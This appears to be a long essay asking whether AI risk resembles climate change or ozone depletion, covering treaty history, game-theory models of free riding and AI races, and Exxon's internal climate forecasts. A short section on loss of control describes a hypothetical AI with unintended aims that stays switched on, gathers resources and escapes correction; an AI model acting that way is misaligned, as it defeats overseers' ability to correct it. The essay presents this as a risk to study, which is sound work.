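# Is AI risk more like climate change than like ozone depletion?

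## Two environmental precedents and the question about AI

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to two earlier dangers that no country could deal with alone. One is the thinning of the ozone layer, the band of gas high in the atmosphere that screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The other is climate change, the warming that carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases cause by trapping heat. Scientists warned about both before the public could see any damage, and both came from products that large industries sold. Governments agreed to cut the ozone-destroying chemicals thirteen years after the first warning, and the layer is recovering. But global emissions have still not clearly begun to fall almost half a century after a comparable warning about carbon dioxide.

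Anyone who picks one of these precedents for AI is therefore also making a forecast. *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, presents the ozone treaty as a source of lessons for "the global crisis of uncontrollable AI". Pessimists instead cite climate change, as a case in which the hoped-for response came late or not at all.

### Ozone

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper predicting that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Manufacturers used CFCs to propel sprays and to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, largely because the compounds react with almost nothing near the ground. This stability lets them survive until they drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom breaks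 up an ozone molecule, emerges intact and then breaks up another. Molina and Rowland had no measurements showing that ozone had been lost. The industry called their work too speculative to justify regulation, and according to the essay *Lessons from Ozone* this argument worked for a while.

In the mid-1970s, years before governments agreed on a treaty, many American shoppers gave up spray cans for pumps and roll-ons. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs from most aerosols. How much the shoppers mattered is disputed. Bagenstose (2022), in *Humanity healed the ozone hole*, quotes the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, who thinks Americans should be proud of the switch and credits public concern with pushing regulators and industry to act. *Lessons from Ozone* rejects the idea that consumer choice explains the outcome and credits the treaty instead. The timing is consistent with both views.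 The switch cut one large use of CFCs in one country a decade before the treaty, but it did not reduce their use in refrigerators, and by the mid-1980s growth in other uses had offset most of the decline.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFCs. Two months later a team from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every southern spring. The readings were so low that the team had at first suspected its instruments, and NASA's software had for years marked similar satellite readings as errors. The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987. Its first version required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and negotiators settled on it before scientists had established what caused the hole. Dozens of countries signed that month.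 Universal membership took more than two decades, so the Center for Humane Technology overstates the precedent when it says that all 198 of today's members agreed in 1987.

Governments then kept strengthening the agreement. In London in 1990 they replaced the planned halving with a full phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. In Kigali in 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, the main CFC substitutes, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

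If present policies hold, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 scientific assessment cited in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. The hole's size in a single year can be a misleading guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest since the early 1990s, while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles on 18 September. Researchers attribute the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole. NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals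 had been at their 2000 peak.

### Climate

Physicists had worked out in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, so any starting date for the climate warnings is a little arbitrary. The Charney report of 1979 is a fair counterpart to Molina and Rowland's paper. A US National Academy of Sciences panel, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated in the report that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee he was 99% confident that the warming under way was not a natural fluctuation. The same year WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments.

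Governments quickly adopted a treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Republican president George H. W. Bush backed and the US Senate ratified unanimously, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). Like the Vienna Convention, it contained no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 introduced them, but only for rich countries. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, which had already signalled its disapproval. The 2009 Copenhagen summit was meant to produce a successor but ended without a binding agreement. In Paris in 2015, governments settled for pledge and review, under which each country sets its own target and reports on it, with no penalty for missing it.

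The ozone and climate efforts both began with a framework convention, followed by a protocol that set numerical limits. Governments then strengthened the Montreal Protocol repeatedly, whereas the Kyoto Protocol went ahead without the largest emitter at the time and the Paris Agreement dropped binding targets. The outcomes differed partly because of what each state stood to gain by acting.

International cooperation on climate change had weakened by the end of 2026. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January, as Anews reported in *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). That month President Trump also withdrew the country from the IPCC and began to withdraw it from the 1992 UN climate convention. The withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027 and will make the United States the first country to leave it, according to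 OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. In November the annual UN summit, COP31 in Antalya, ended without an overall agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. No UN climate summit had ended that way since Copenhagen, according to Centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla*. Delegates did agree on 36 narrower items, according to the presidency's count reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

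The emissions figures are bad but not hopeless. Countries emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to *UNEP* (2026), Carbon Brief's article on a UNEP report. Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016, but UNEP now calls a breach of the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit unavoidable. Keeping the overshoot as small as possible would require an 18% cut in emissions by 2030, and current pledges would deliver 5–8% if countries kept them all. The same report projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their promises and 2.8°C on the current path, according to Borenstein's *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

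### What AI risk means

AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. Someone could misuse a capable system, for example to design a pathogen or cripple a power grid. A system that many people rely on could fail by accident. People could also lose control of an AI system, which is the least familiar and most disputed of the three routes to harm.

The argument for it goes roughly as follows. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. A good score does not guarantee that the system has the aims its developers intended, and nobody can yet reliably work out its aims by examining the numbers. A system that plans well will achieve almost any aim better if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so a system with the wrong aim could come into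 conflict with its operators. If such systems came to outperform people at most tasks, people might no longer be able to correct them.

Researchers can take this risk seriously without thinking it likely, because the harm would be vast and perhaps irreversible. Some sceptics doubt that today's methods will produce systems capable of such harm, or systems with stable aims. Others expect testing and gradual release to expose the faults in time. Still others object mainly to the attention the subject gets. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* lists harms these critics say AI already causes, among them exploited labour, stolen data and a heavy use of resources that worsens climate change.

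The evidence for AI risk is closer to that for ozone depletion in 1974, when the case rested on a mechanism and a prediction. Scientists later measured the ozone loss over Antarctica, but no one has made an equivalent measurement of the harm feared from AI. The mechanism proposed for AI risk is also much less firm than chlorine chemistry, which other laboratories could check.

### The 2023 statement and its comparisons

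In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, along with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Climate scientists also signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and worked at Meta at the time, did not sign, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

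The statement mentioned neither climate change nor ozone, but people argued about both. One critic quoted in Vice's *AI CEOs say AI poses risk of extinction* objected to putting AI on a level with "climate change and pandemics", although the statement had not paired those two. In an online discussion among people sympathetic to the statement, a reader complained that it left out climate change, which the reader considered the one major risk the world was handling well. Giving AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war did not seem reassuring to this reader, because those risks receive so little.

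The replies mixed two kinds of reasons. Some were about the dangers themselves, saying that AI involved far fewer actors than climate change, was for the moment less a part of daily life, and might cause harm abruptly. Others were about tactics. One reader feared that in the United States, a comparison with climate change would draw criticism from the left for belittling warming and from the right for sounding like another invented crisis. This tactical concern may be sound, but it doesn't affect whether the two problems are alike.

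Someone then proposed ozone depletion as the analogy. The objection was that ozone had been trivially easy to solve, because substitutes existed when the rules came in and the rules had to reach only a couple of hundred factories, so the analogy would suggest that AI was easy too. Another reader replied that the size of a danger depends on what happens if nobody acts, even if the problem turns out to be simple to solve.

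That answer seems right, and the ozone problem looks easy partly because of hindsight. Spray cans did have ready alternatives, but according to *Lessons from Ozone*, Du Pont, a leading CFC maker, announced workable substitutes for refrigeration only after governments had signed the protocol. The problem may have become simple because regulation made the old product unsaleable. Still, the objection matters, because someone who expects another Montreal will put effort into a treaty among a few producers, while someone who expects another climate struggle will prepare for decades of mass campaigning and party conflict.

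### Four features, and what would count as evidence

The case for likening AI to climate change rests on four features.

The first is diffuse and delayed harm, which does not separate the precedents neatly, because CFCs also spread worldwide and linger for decades. Solomon's test, as Bagenstose reports it, is whether people can perceive a problem, whether they feel it personally and whether practical solutions exist. Ozone depletion met all three criteria. People understood sunburn and feared skin cancer. AI would resemble climate change if its harms built up in small steps that nobody could trace to a particular system, and if a country that held back bore the losses while the rest benefited. Evidence that systems built by a country's companies are likely to harm its own citizens soon would count against the resemblance.

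The second difference is how entrenched the industry is. A handful of sectors used most CFCs, while nearly the whole world economy runs on fossil fuels. The comparison with climate change is stronger if AI becomes similarly hard to do without, or if company records show firms spreading doubt about dangers they privately accept. It is weaker if the few companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) could switch to a safer product and still make money, as the CFC makers did.

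The third feature, contested expert opinion, can mean either that experts disagree or that the public mistakenly thinks they do. Climate scientists have largely agreed for decades, while much of the public heard that they were divided. AI would resemble climate change in this respect if surveys showed that researchers broadly agreed but the public believed they didn't. If researchers were actually split, AI would be more like ozone in the 1970s, and the Montreal Protocol shows that governments can sign a treaty before the science is complete. It also matters whether an activity continues or stops until scientists agree. In 1975 Du Pont said it would stop making CFCs only if a worldwide scientific consensus emerged. The more recent *Statement on Superintelligence* instead calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific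 consensus that it can be done safely.

Long inaction, the last of the four, differs from the other three because it is the outcome they are supposed to explain. Counting it as another resemblance would count the same evidence twice. Its length also depends on the starting date. The British mathematician I. J. Good was writing about machines that design better machines in 1965, and measured from then, the wait for action on AI is already longer than the wait on climate since the Charney report. Measured from the 2023 statement, it is three years. The American ban on CFC aerosols came four years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and the IPCC was created nine years after the Charney report. Binding limits on frontier AI by the mid-2030s would match the pace of action on ozone. If laws pass but the danger keeps growing, the result would match the climate record, however early the laws came.

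## Who is harmed, when, and what each state gains by acting

Climate change and AI differ in where and when their harm falls, though discussions of the long-term future tend to group them together. Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, compared them on eight attributes: scientific certainty, geography, timing, whether harm grows in proportion to its cause, how far early choices limit later ones, who is accountable, whether anyone has the capacity to act, and what acting costs. He found that climate change might be the harder problem to govern because it more clearly sets one generation against another. People who cut emissions today bear the cost, while much of the benefit goes to people not yet born. People who make AI safer, by contrast, may well be protecting themselves. Ojanen also found that both problems could end in irreversible lock-in, through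 a climate tipping point or advanced AI that pursues the wrong aims, and he recommended precaution in both cases.

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, is gloomier about AI. He describes climate change as a slow crisis that governments struggle to address even though scientists largely agree about it. AI moves fast, experts have reached no consensus, and governments are even less willing to coordinate. The two assessments are compatible, because if serious harm from AI is only years away, the people who would bear the burden of preventing it would also suffer it, but they have less time to work out what to do. Chesterman cites a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Regulators can act easily early on, when they know little about the risks, but acting has become difficult by the time they know more.

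*Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, from the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, summarises a 2022 paper in which Seth Baum and three colleagues compared AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. They concluded that even an extremely severe risk may not move anyone to act, and that efforts to reduce a risk often depend on the support of people who stand to lose by them. They attributed global warming and AI risk partly to powerful corporations pursuing profit. They found asteroids encouraging, because officials came to take seriously a danger that people used to laugh at. But asteroid defence doesn't require a large industry to give up its product, so it is weak evidence about AI.

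*Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by the political scientist Peter Katzenstein, draws on his colleague Bentley Allan's account of how climate scientists won governments' attention. They presented warming as a security threat with possibly catastrophic consequences while they still disagreed about its scale and timing. People worried about AI may therefore get governments' attention without an agreed probability of disaster, though emissions kept rising after climate scientists got it. Katzenstein also says that AI is harder to forecast than climate. Climate scientists know the physical laws that air and water obey, even if they cannot predict what people will do, but anyone who knew exactly what a future invention would be could probably build it now.

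### Victims, delay, visibility and reversibility

| | Ozone depletion | Climate change | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | People everywhere, though skin cancer mainly threatens those with light skin | People everywhere, with the heaviest losses in poorer countries | Possibly everyone, including the builders and their fellow citizens |
| Delay | Decades | Decades to centuries | Perhaps years for a sudden disaster, longer for gradual harms |
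| Visibility | A hole on satellite maps, and a familiar disease | Heat, fire and melting ice, which people cannot trace to one emitter | Many small incidents, but no clear early sign of the worst outcomes |
| Reversibility | The layer recovers over decades once releases stop | Seas go on rising long after emissions stop | People can recover from most accidents, but not from extinction or a permanent loss of control |

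The delay before harm occurs explains less about whether states act than one might expect. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007), a legal scholar's comparison of the ozone and climate protocols, reports that American officials in the 1980s expected the ozone layer, without controls, to be 15.7% thinner by 2050 and 50% thinner by 2100. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, mostly among people who could not yet have been born. Officials also chose a fairly low discount rate, the annual percentage by which analysts mark down future costs and benefits. The ozone treaty, like a climate treaty, therefore required living people to pay to protect their descendants. I think they agreed quickly because the cost was small.

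Whether one expects harm from AI to be delayed depends partly on how far one trusts the companies building it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that these companies claim they will achieve AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people) within the decade. If they are right, and the dangers arrive with AGI, the victims would include the companies' executives and most of today's voters. The harm would then come with less delay than ozone loss did. But the companies' claims are predictions about a product, not measurements of harm, and a company that is raising money has reasons to promise early delivery.

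Some of the harm would also come slowly. Grey and Segerie distinguish sudden disasters from harms that accumulate, such as a gradual loss of the ability to tell true reports from false ones, or a growing dependence on machines to think for us. Nobody could easily trace these gradual harms to one system or company, and in this respect they closely resemble the harms from warming. An engineered pandemic or a system that escapes control is less like warming.

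Reversibility matters because governments often wait for a disaster before acting. Chesterman argues that major changes in world institutions require a crisis, and points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. People could not learn this way from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone or left humanity permanently powerless. The ozone case is more hopeful because a measurement, not a disaster, alarmed people in 1985. The hole was easy to picture, and by 1987 it had grown to the size of the United States. A smaller AI incident or a convincing demonstration might cause similar alarm. Chesterman saw signs of this in mid-2026, when the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, raised fears about cybersecurity.

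### What the United States expected to gain

Chesterman complains that writers on AI governance often explain why "we" need global rules without explaining why those who hold power would create them. Sunstein explains the ozone and climate treaties by national self-interest. He collected estimates that American analysts and officials had when they made their decisions.

| Agreement | Who complies | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net |
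|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | All parties | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal | US alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) | All parties | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto | US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, the United States could expect about $170 in benefits for every dollar it spent under the Montreal Protocol, and about four cents for every dollar under the Kyoto Protocol. Sunstein concedes that the EPA may have wanted the ozone treaty and skewed its estimates to support it. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the United States would still have gained by cutting CFCs on its own.

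By acting alone, the United States would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The loss would have been 10.4% instead of 15.7% by 2050, but 49% instead of 50% by 2100, because other countries' use of ozone-depleting chemicals was growing. With every country in the treaty, the expected loss in 2100 was 1.2%. The United States therefore had a reason to act without waiting for other countries, and a further reason to bring them into the treaty.

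The Kyoto figures came from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who expected the protocol to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The protocol required only rich countries to cut emissions, and only to slightly below their 1990 levels. Some had already met their targets. Russia's target was its 1990 level, and its economic troubles had already taken its emissions 30% below that. Germany accepted an 8% cut after the collapse of East German industry had already cut its emissions by 10%. The United States would have paid the most, despite the small expected benefit.

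These estimates are uncertain. Nordhaus and Boyer put the American cost between $91 billion and $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. The benefits depend on the discount rate and on how much weight an analyst gives to a small chance of catastrophe, and Sunstein cites later work that put the total damage from climate change far higher. He says he is explaining the American decision, not defending it. When Sunstein published a shorter version of the article in 2008, the environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw replied that cost-benefit analysis was an unreliable method. Magraw (2008) also thought Sunstein had underestimated the importance of a simpler difference between the two problems. Far more activities cause climate change than cause ozone depletion, and far more has to change to stop it.

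That objection seems right, but it also helps to explain why Kyoto looked so much more expensive in Sunstein's table. For AI, the costs and benefits of restraint are both open to dispute. The economic benefits that companies claim for AI make restraint look expensive, but some of the danger is domestic. A government that makes a company fix an unsafe system sold at home protects its own citizens, whatever other governments do. This part of AI risk resembles ozone depletion. The same rule does much less against a dangerous system built abroad.

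### An illustration with ten states

To see the difference, suppose ten equal states each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous activity, and each state that holds back loses 10. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the real treaties.

Suppose first that each act of restraint gives every state 12, including the state that acts. A state that acts alone then gains 2. If all ten act, each gains 110. A state that stays out while the other nine act gets 108, so it does slightly better by joining. This is roughly the United States' position on ozone, and it explains Sunstein's claim that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but when none of them cooperate, all end up worse off than if they all had.

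Now suppose that restraint costs a state 10 and gives every state, including itself, only 3. A state that acts alone loses 7. If all ten act, each gains 20, so every state would prefer that to a world in which none acts. But a state that free rides on the other nine gains 27, and its own restraint would leave it 7 worse off however many others take part. Economists usually describe climate change in this way.

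Real states are unequal, and this mattered more than the example shows. On ozone, many developing countries did not expect the benefits of cuts to cover their cost. India and China objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90% of its CFCs. They obtained funding and ten years in which they could increase their CFC use before having to cut it. The Kyoto Protocol was also a worse deal for the United States than the climate version of the example suggests. The United States expected to lose even if every party complied, so only a different treaty could have solved the problem.

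### Treaties that enforce themselves

A government can punish free riders within its country, but no authority above states can punish states that free ride. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, took this as the defining feature of environmental treaties. A treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying in than by leaving, and if outsiders have no reason to join. Barrett built two models of such treaties, one of them an infinitely repeated game, and found in both that the treaties could do little.

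The climate version of the example shows why. Suppose that members of a treaty hold back only if doing so benefits them as a group. Three members would each get 9 from their joint restraint and pay 10, so they would not hold back. Four would each get 12 and pay 10. None of the four has a reason to leave, because the other three would then stop holding back and the deserter would lose its net gain of 2. A fifth member would do better to leave, because the other four would carry on without it. It would then get 12 and pay nothing, compared with a net gain of 5 inside the treaty. The treaty therefore settles at four members out of ten, each with a net gain of 2, although full cooperation would have given every country a net gain of 20.

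*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) formally proves the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in this way. Depending on the problem, three countries may be too many or 200 may be few enough.

Trade restrictions can change the result. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. In the ten-state example, suppose that treaty members stop trading with outsiders and that each lost trading partner costs a state 2. With six members, a seventh state would get 5 by joining and 6 by staying out, so it stays out. Once there are seven members, an eighth would get 10 by joining and only 7 by staying out. From then on, every remaining state does better by joining, and when all ten are members, none of them loses any trade.

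As more countries joined the ozone treaty, the market for refrigerants outside it shrank until holdouts had little choice but to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. India, which had planned to expand its production of CFCs, resisted at first. Chemical companies could also expect a growing market for substitutes under the treaty. Sunstein notes that Du Pont wanted as many countries as possible to take part so that production would not move to countries that had not signed.

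The treaty's own procedure for dealing with violations was much weaker. Victor (2000) found that it could handle only fairly minor cases and the stronger sanctions lay outside it. He warned that environmental treaties often contain bold commitments that change a country's behaviour only where the change already suits that country. The Russian and German targets under Kyoto fit this description.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would be hard to copy for climate. A country can refuse to import refrigerators that contain CFCs without much disturbing the rest of its trade, but almost every product takes energy to make. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but feared that trade restrictions strong enough to do so might lack credibility and legitimacy. He proposed separate,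 linked agreements, each dealing with particular gases. In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, Barrett and several co-authors again called for narrow, binding agreements on the model of Montreal, with trade measures, which pledge and review lacks.

### Whether free riding is the real obstacle

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with officials and other insiders, and found weak evidence for the common assumption that free riding explains the failure on climate. They argue that the conflict is within countries. Climate policy creates winners and losers at home, and a government acts when the winners have more political power. A coal region that faces closure will resist a carbon tax whether or not other countries adopt one, and a government that depends on the region's votes will take that resistance into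 account.

They predicted that if free riding were the main problem, governments would match their own efforts to those of other governments and would do little without a treaty to restrain free riders. They did not find that governments behaved this way. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, objected that standard models of collective action make neither prediction, so the test could not count against those models.

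The ten-state example supports the objection, at least on the first point. When each act of restraint is worth 3 and costs 10, a state does best by staying out whatever the others do, so the model predicts that its policy will not respond to theirs. The second prediction also fails if some measures save a state at least as much as they cost. For example, a country that would never close its steel mills alone may still insulate its houses.

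However, this defence makes it hard to say what evidence would support the free-riding explanation, because free riding would be compatible both with governments that copy each other and with governments that ignore each other. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained their position in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. The dispute suggests that anyone who blames free riding for inaction should have better evidence than the inaction itself, though it doesn't show that free riding is unimportant.

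The history of the two protocols partly supports each side. President Bush rejected Kyoto partly because it exempted China and India, which sounds like a complaint about free riders. He also rejected it because he expected it to harm the American economy, which would have mattered even if both countries had joined. On ozone, the British government opposed strict limits while it was worried about Imperial Chemical Industries, a large British producer of CFCs. Within the Reagan administration, the EPA wanted strong controls and the budget office resisted them. The national interest that Sunstein describes emerged from such disputes. A cost-benefit study settled the American one, but it might have made less difference if producers had still been fighting hard.

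What would work for AI depends on which explanation is right. If governments mainly fear that rivals will race ahead, they need a treaty they can verify. If the main obstacle is that AI companies and their investors would lose money, a government might restrain them without a treaty once enough voters wanted it to. The offer "we will stop if you stop" may also be less persuasive than it sounds. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten of the countries that emit the most carbon. A foreign government's promise to act on climate increased people's support for ambitious policy in their own country only when the promise was unconditional. The experiments measured public opinion on climate, so they are at best a hint about how governments would bargain over AI.

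### The race and the prize

The argument that AI is a worse dilemma than climate change starts from what a country or company might gain by defecting. A country that free rides on others' emission cuts saves some money, whereas one that builds vastly superior AI while others hold back might gain a lasting military and economic lead. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes this case. It argues that defection in fishing and climate becomes less attractive over time because overfishing leaves fewer fish to catch, countries meet repeatedly and can punish cheats, and everyone can see the damage. A lead in AI does not shrink with use and might even compound. The race might also have only one round, because the winner could lock in its advantage, and rivals cannot easily see how far ahead a competitor is or how careless it has been.

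The author is probably too hopeful about climate. Worsening damage makes each country's own cuts more valuable to it, but the country can still benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own. In the ten-state example, if an act of restraint became worth 5 instead of 3, a state acting alone would still lose 5. The post's AI payoffs are also assumptions, which the author chose to show the direction of incentives. The argument depends on how large the prize is compared with the benefit of mutual restraint.

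In the same illustration, suppose that each state still gives up 10 by holding back on AI, but that restraint works only if everyone takes part, because a single reckless project could endanger all. If all ten hold back, each gets 30, a net gain of 20. A state that races while the other nine hold back wins a prize of 15. If any of the others races too, nobody wins the prize, and a state that held back has given up its 10 for nothing.

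Let p be the probability a state gives to all nine others holding back. It expects 30p − 10 from restraint and 15p from racing, so restraint pays only if

30p − 10 > 15p,

which means that p must be above two thirds. Here, unlike in the climate example, a state that fully trusts the others has no wish to defect. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and may each be tempted to chase a hare instead.

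The larger the prize, the more confident a state must be that the others will hold back before restraint becomes its better choice. With a prize of 18, it must be more than 83% sure. With a prize of 20 or more, racing is at least as good as restraint even for a state that is certain the others will hold back. The stag hunt has then become a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the others no longer gives a state a reason to hold back. People who disagree about whether an AI treaty is possible may be disagreeing about whether the prize is that large.

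The prize for winning the race may also be illusory, because a country that loses control of what it has built gains nothing, and haste makes losing control more likely. The blog post treats this as the strongest objection to the race argument. If the prize in the example falls to zero, a state needs to see only a one in three chance that the others will hold back before it does the same. But governments act on perceived costs and benefits, as in Sunstein's account of the ozone and climate decisions, so a government that believes it can race safely will act as if the prize were real. Convincing evidence that developers cannot control powerful systems would therefore change the incentives even without a treaty. So would evidence that a lead cannot last, for instance because spies or hackers can steal a finished model.

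Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent for states holding back when they have much to gain, since the superpowers agreed to limit testing and the spread of weapons. The post's author thinks AI lacks much of what made those agreements possible. A country under nuclear attack could strike back, but a country that lost a race to superintelligence might have no means of retaliation. AI development is also harder to detect, because it happens inside data centres, while nuclear tests shake the ground and leave traces in the air. Diplomats had decades to build the nuclear agreements and may have only years for AI.

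### Binding a few firms

The most common reply to this pessimism is that AI policy has far fewer actors to reach. Climate policy has to reach the cars, homes and farms of billions of people who burn fuel, whereas Chesterman notes that only a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI systems to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards. Governments retain power over those companies and over the markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs they depend on. Only a few countries matter so far. Katzenstein puts global spending on AI at $80 billion in 2021, with half of it in the United States and a quarter in China. Spending has changed a great deal since, but by that measure two governments had authority over three quarters of the activity.

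The illustration supports the reply up to a point. If nine other states must all hold back, and each decides independently, a state must think each is about 96% likely to do so before it can put the chance that all nine will above two thirds. If only two others matter, 82% each is enough. With fewer states to check, inspectors also have fewer places to visit. The blog post's author suggests monitoring computing power, one of the few inputs to AI development that outsiders can observe.

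But having few states involved doesn't help if each stands to gain too much from winning, which is one way to read Barrett's result that even three countries can be too many. Two rivals who both believe that winning is worth more than mutual safety will race each other as surely as ten would. A single defector also does more damage in the AI example, where it destroys the whole benefit, than in the climate example, where the world still gets nine tenths of the benefit if nine of the ten states act. The number of possible defectors will grow if the cost of building a dangerous system falls, or if developers publish their models for anyone to copy and modify.

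A treaty among a few producers would therefore have to reduce the reward for racing, as the Montreal Protocol reduced the reward for making CFCs. If members could cut a racer's expected prize from 25 to 10 by denying it advanced chips or access to their markets, restraint would be the better choice for any state that thought the others more likely than not to hold back. Timing would matter more than it did for CFCs, because a country that expected to win the AI race outright would care little about losing trade afterwards. The restrictions would have to stop it from winning, whereas a country that kept making CFCs lost customers each year and could still join the treaty later.

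## What company records show about oil, CFC and AI firms

A treaty among a few producers is much easier to reach if the producers aren't fighting it. Oil companies fought limits on carbon dioxide for decades, while Du Pont resisted limits on CFCs for about twelve years and then supported them. To see which of them the AI companies resemble, we can compare the industries on five points: what each knew privately, what it said in public, whether it funded efforts to cast doubt on the risks, what it spent on politics, and whether it had a substitute to sell.

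### Exxon's forecasts

In 2015 journalists uncovered memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned executives about global warming since at least 1977. The memos did not show how good the company's science was. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested that in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) by comparing the company's forecasts with the temperatures that followed. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections, dated 1977 to 2003, in 12 of them. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

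The first test compared the projected warming per decade with the measured warming. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. This is hard on a modeller who understood the climate but guessed wrongly how much fuel people would burn. The second test therefore compared warming with radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. It expressed each result as the warming implied by a doubling of carbon dioxide:

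implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing),

where 3.7 is the forcing that a doubling produces. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of one forecast. If each graph or table counts only once, ten of 12 passed the first test and nine passed the second. The paper's headline range of 63–83% accurate comes from these different ways of counting.

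Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, compared with 69% for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. James Hansen's projections, presented to Congress in 1988, scored between 38% and 66% on the first test. On average, Exxon expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the academic and government scientists expected 0.19°C.

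In public the company described the science differently. A 1988 internal memo recommended emphasising the uncertainty in the science. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough to distinguish the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide from those of 450. A graph Exxon's scientists drew in 1982 showed a 1.3°C difference in warming between those levels. That is about 3°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, the same as the Charney panel's estimate. The scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2004 the company was still saying that scientific uncertainty prevented anyone from measuring the human role in warming.

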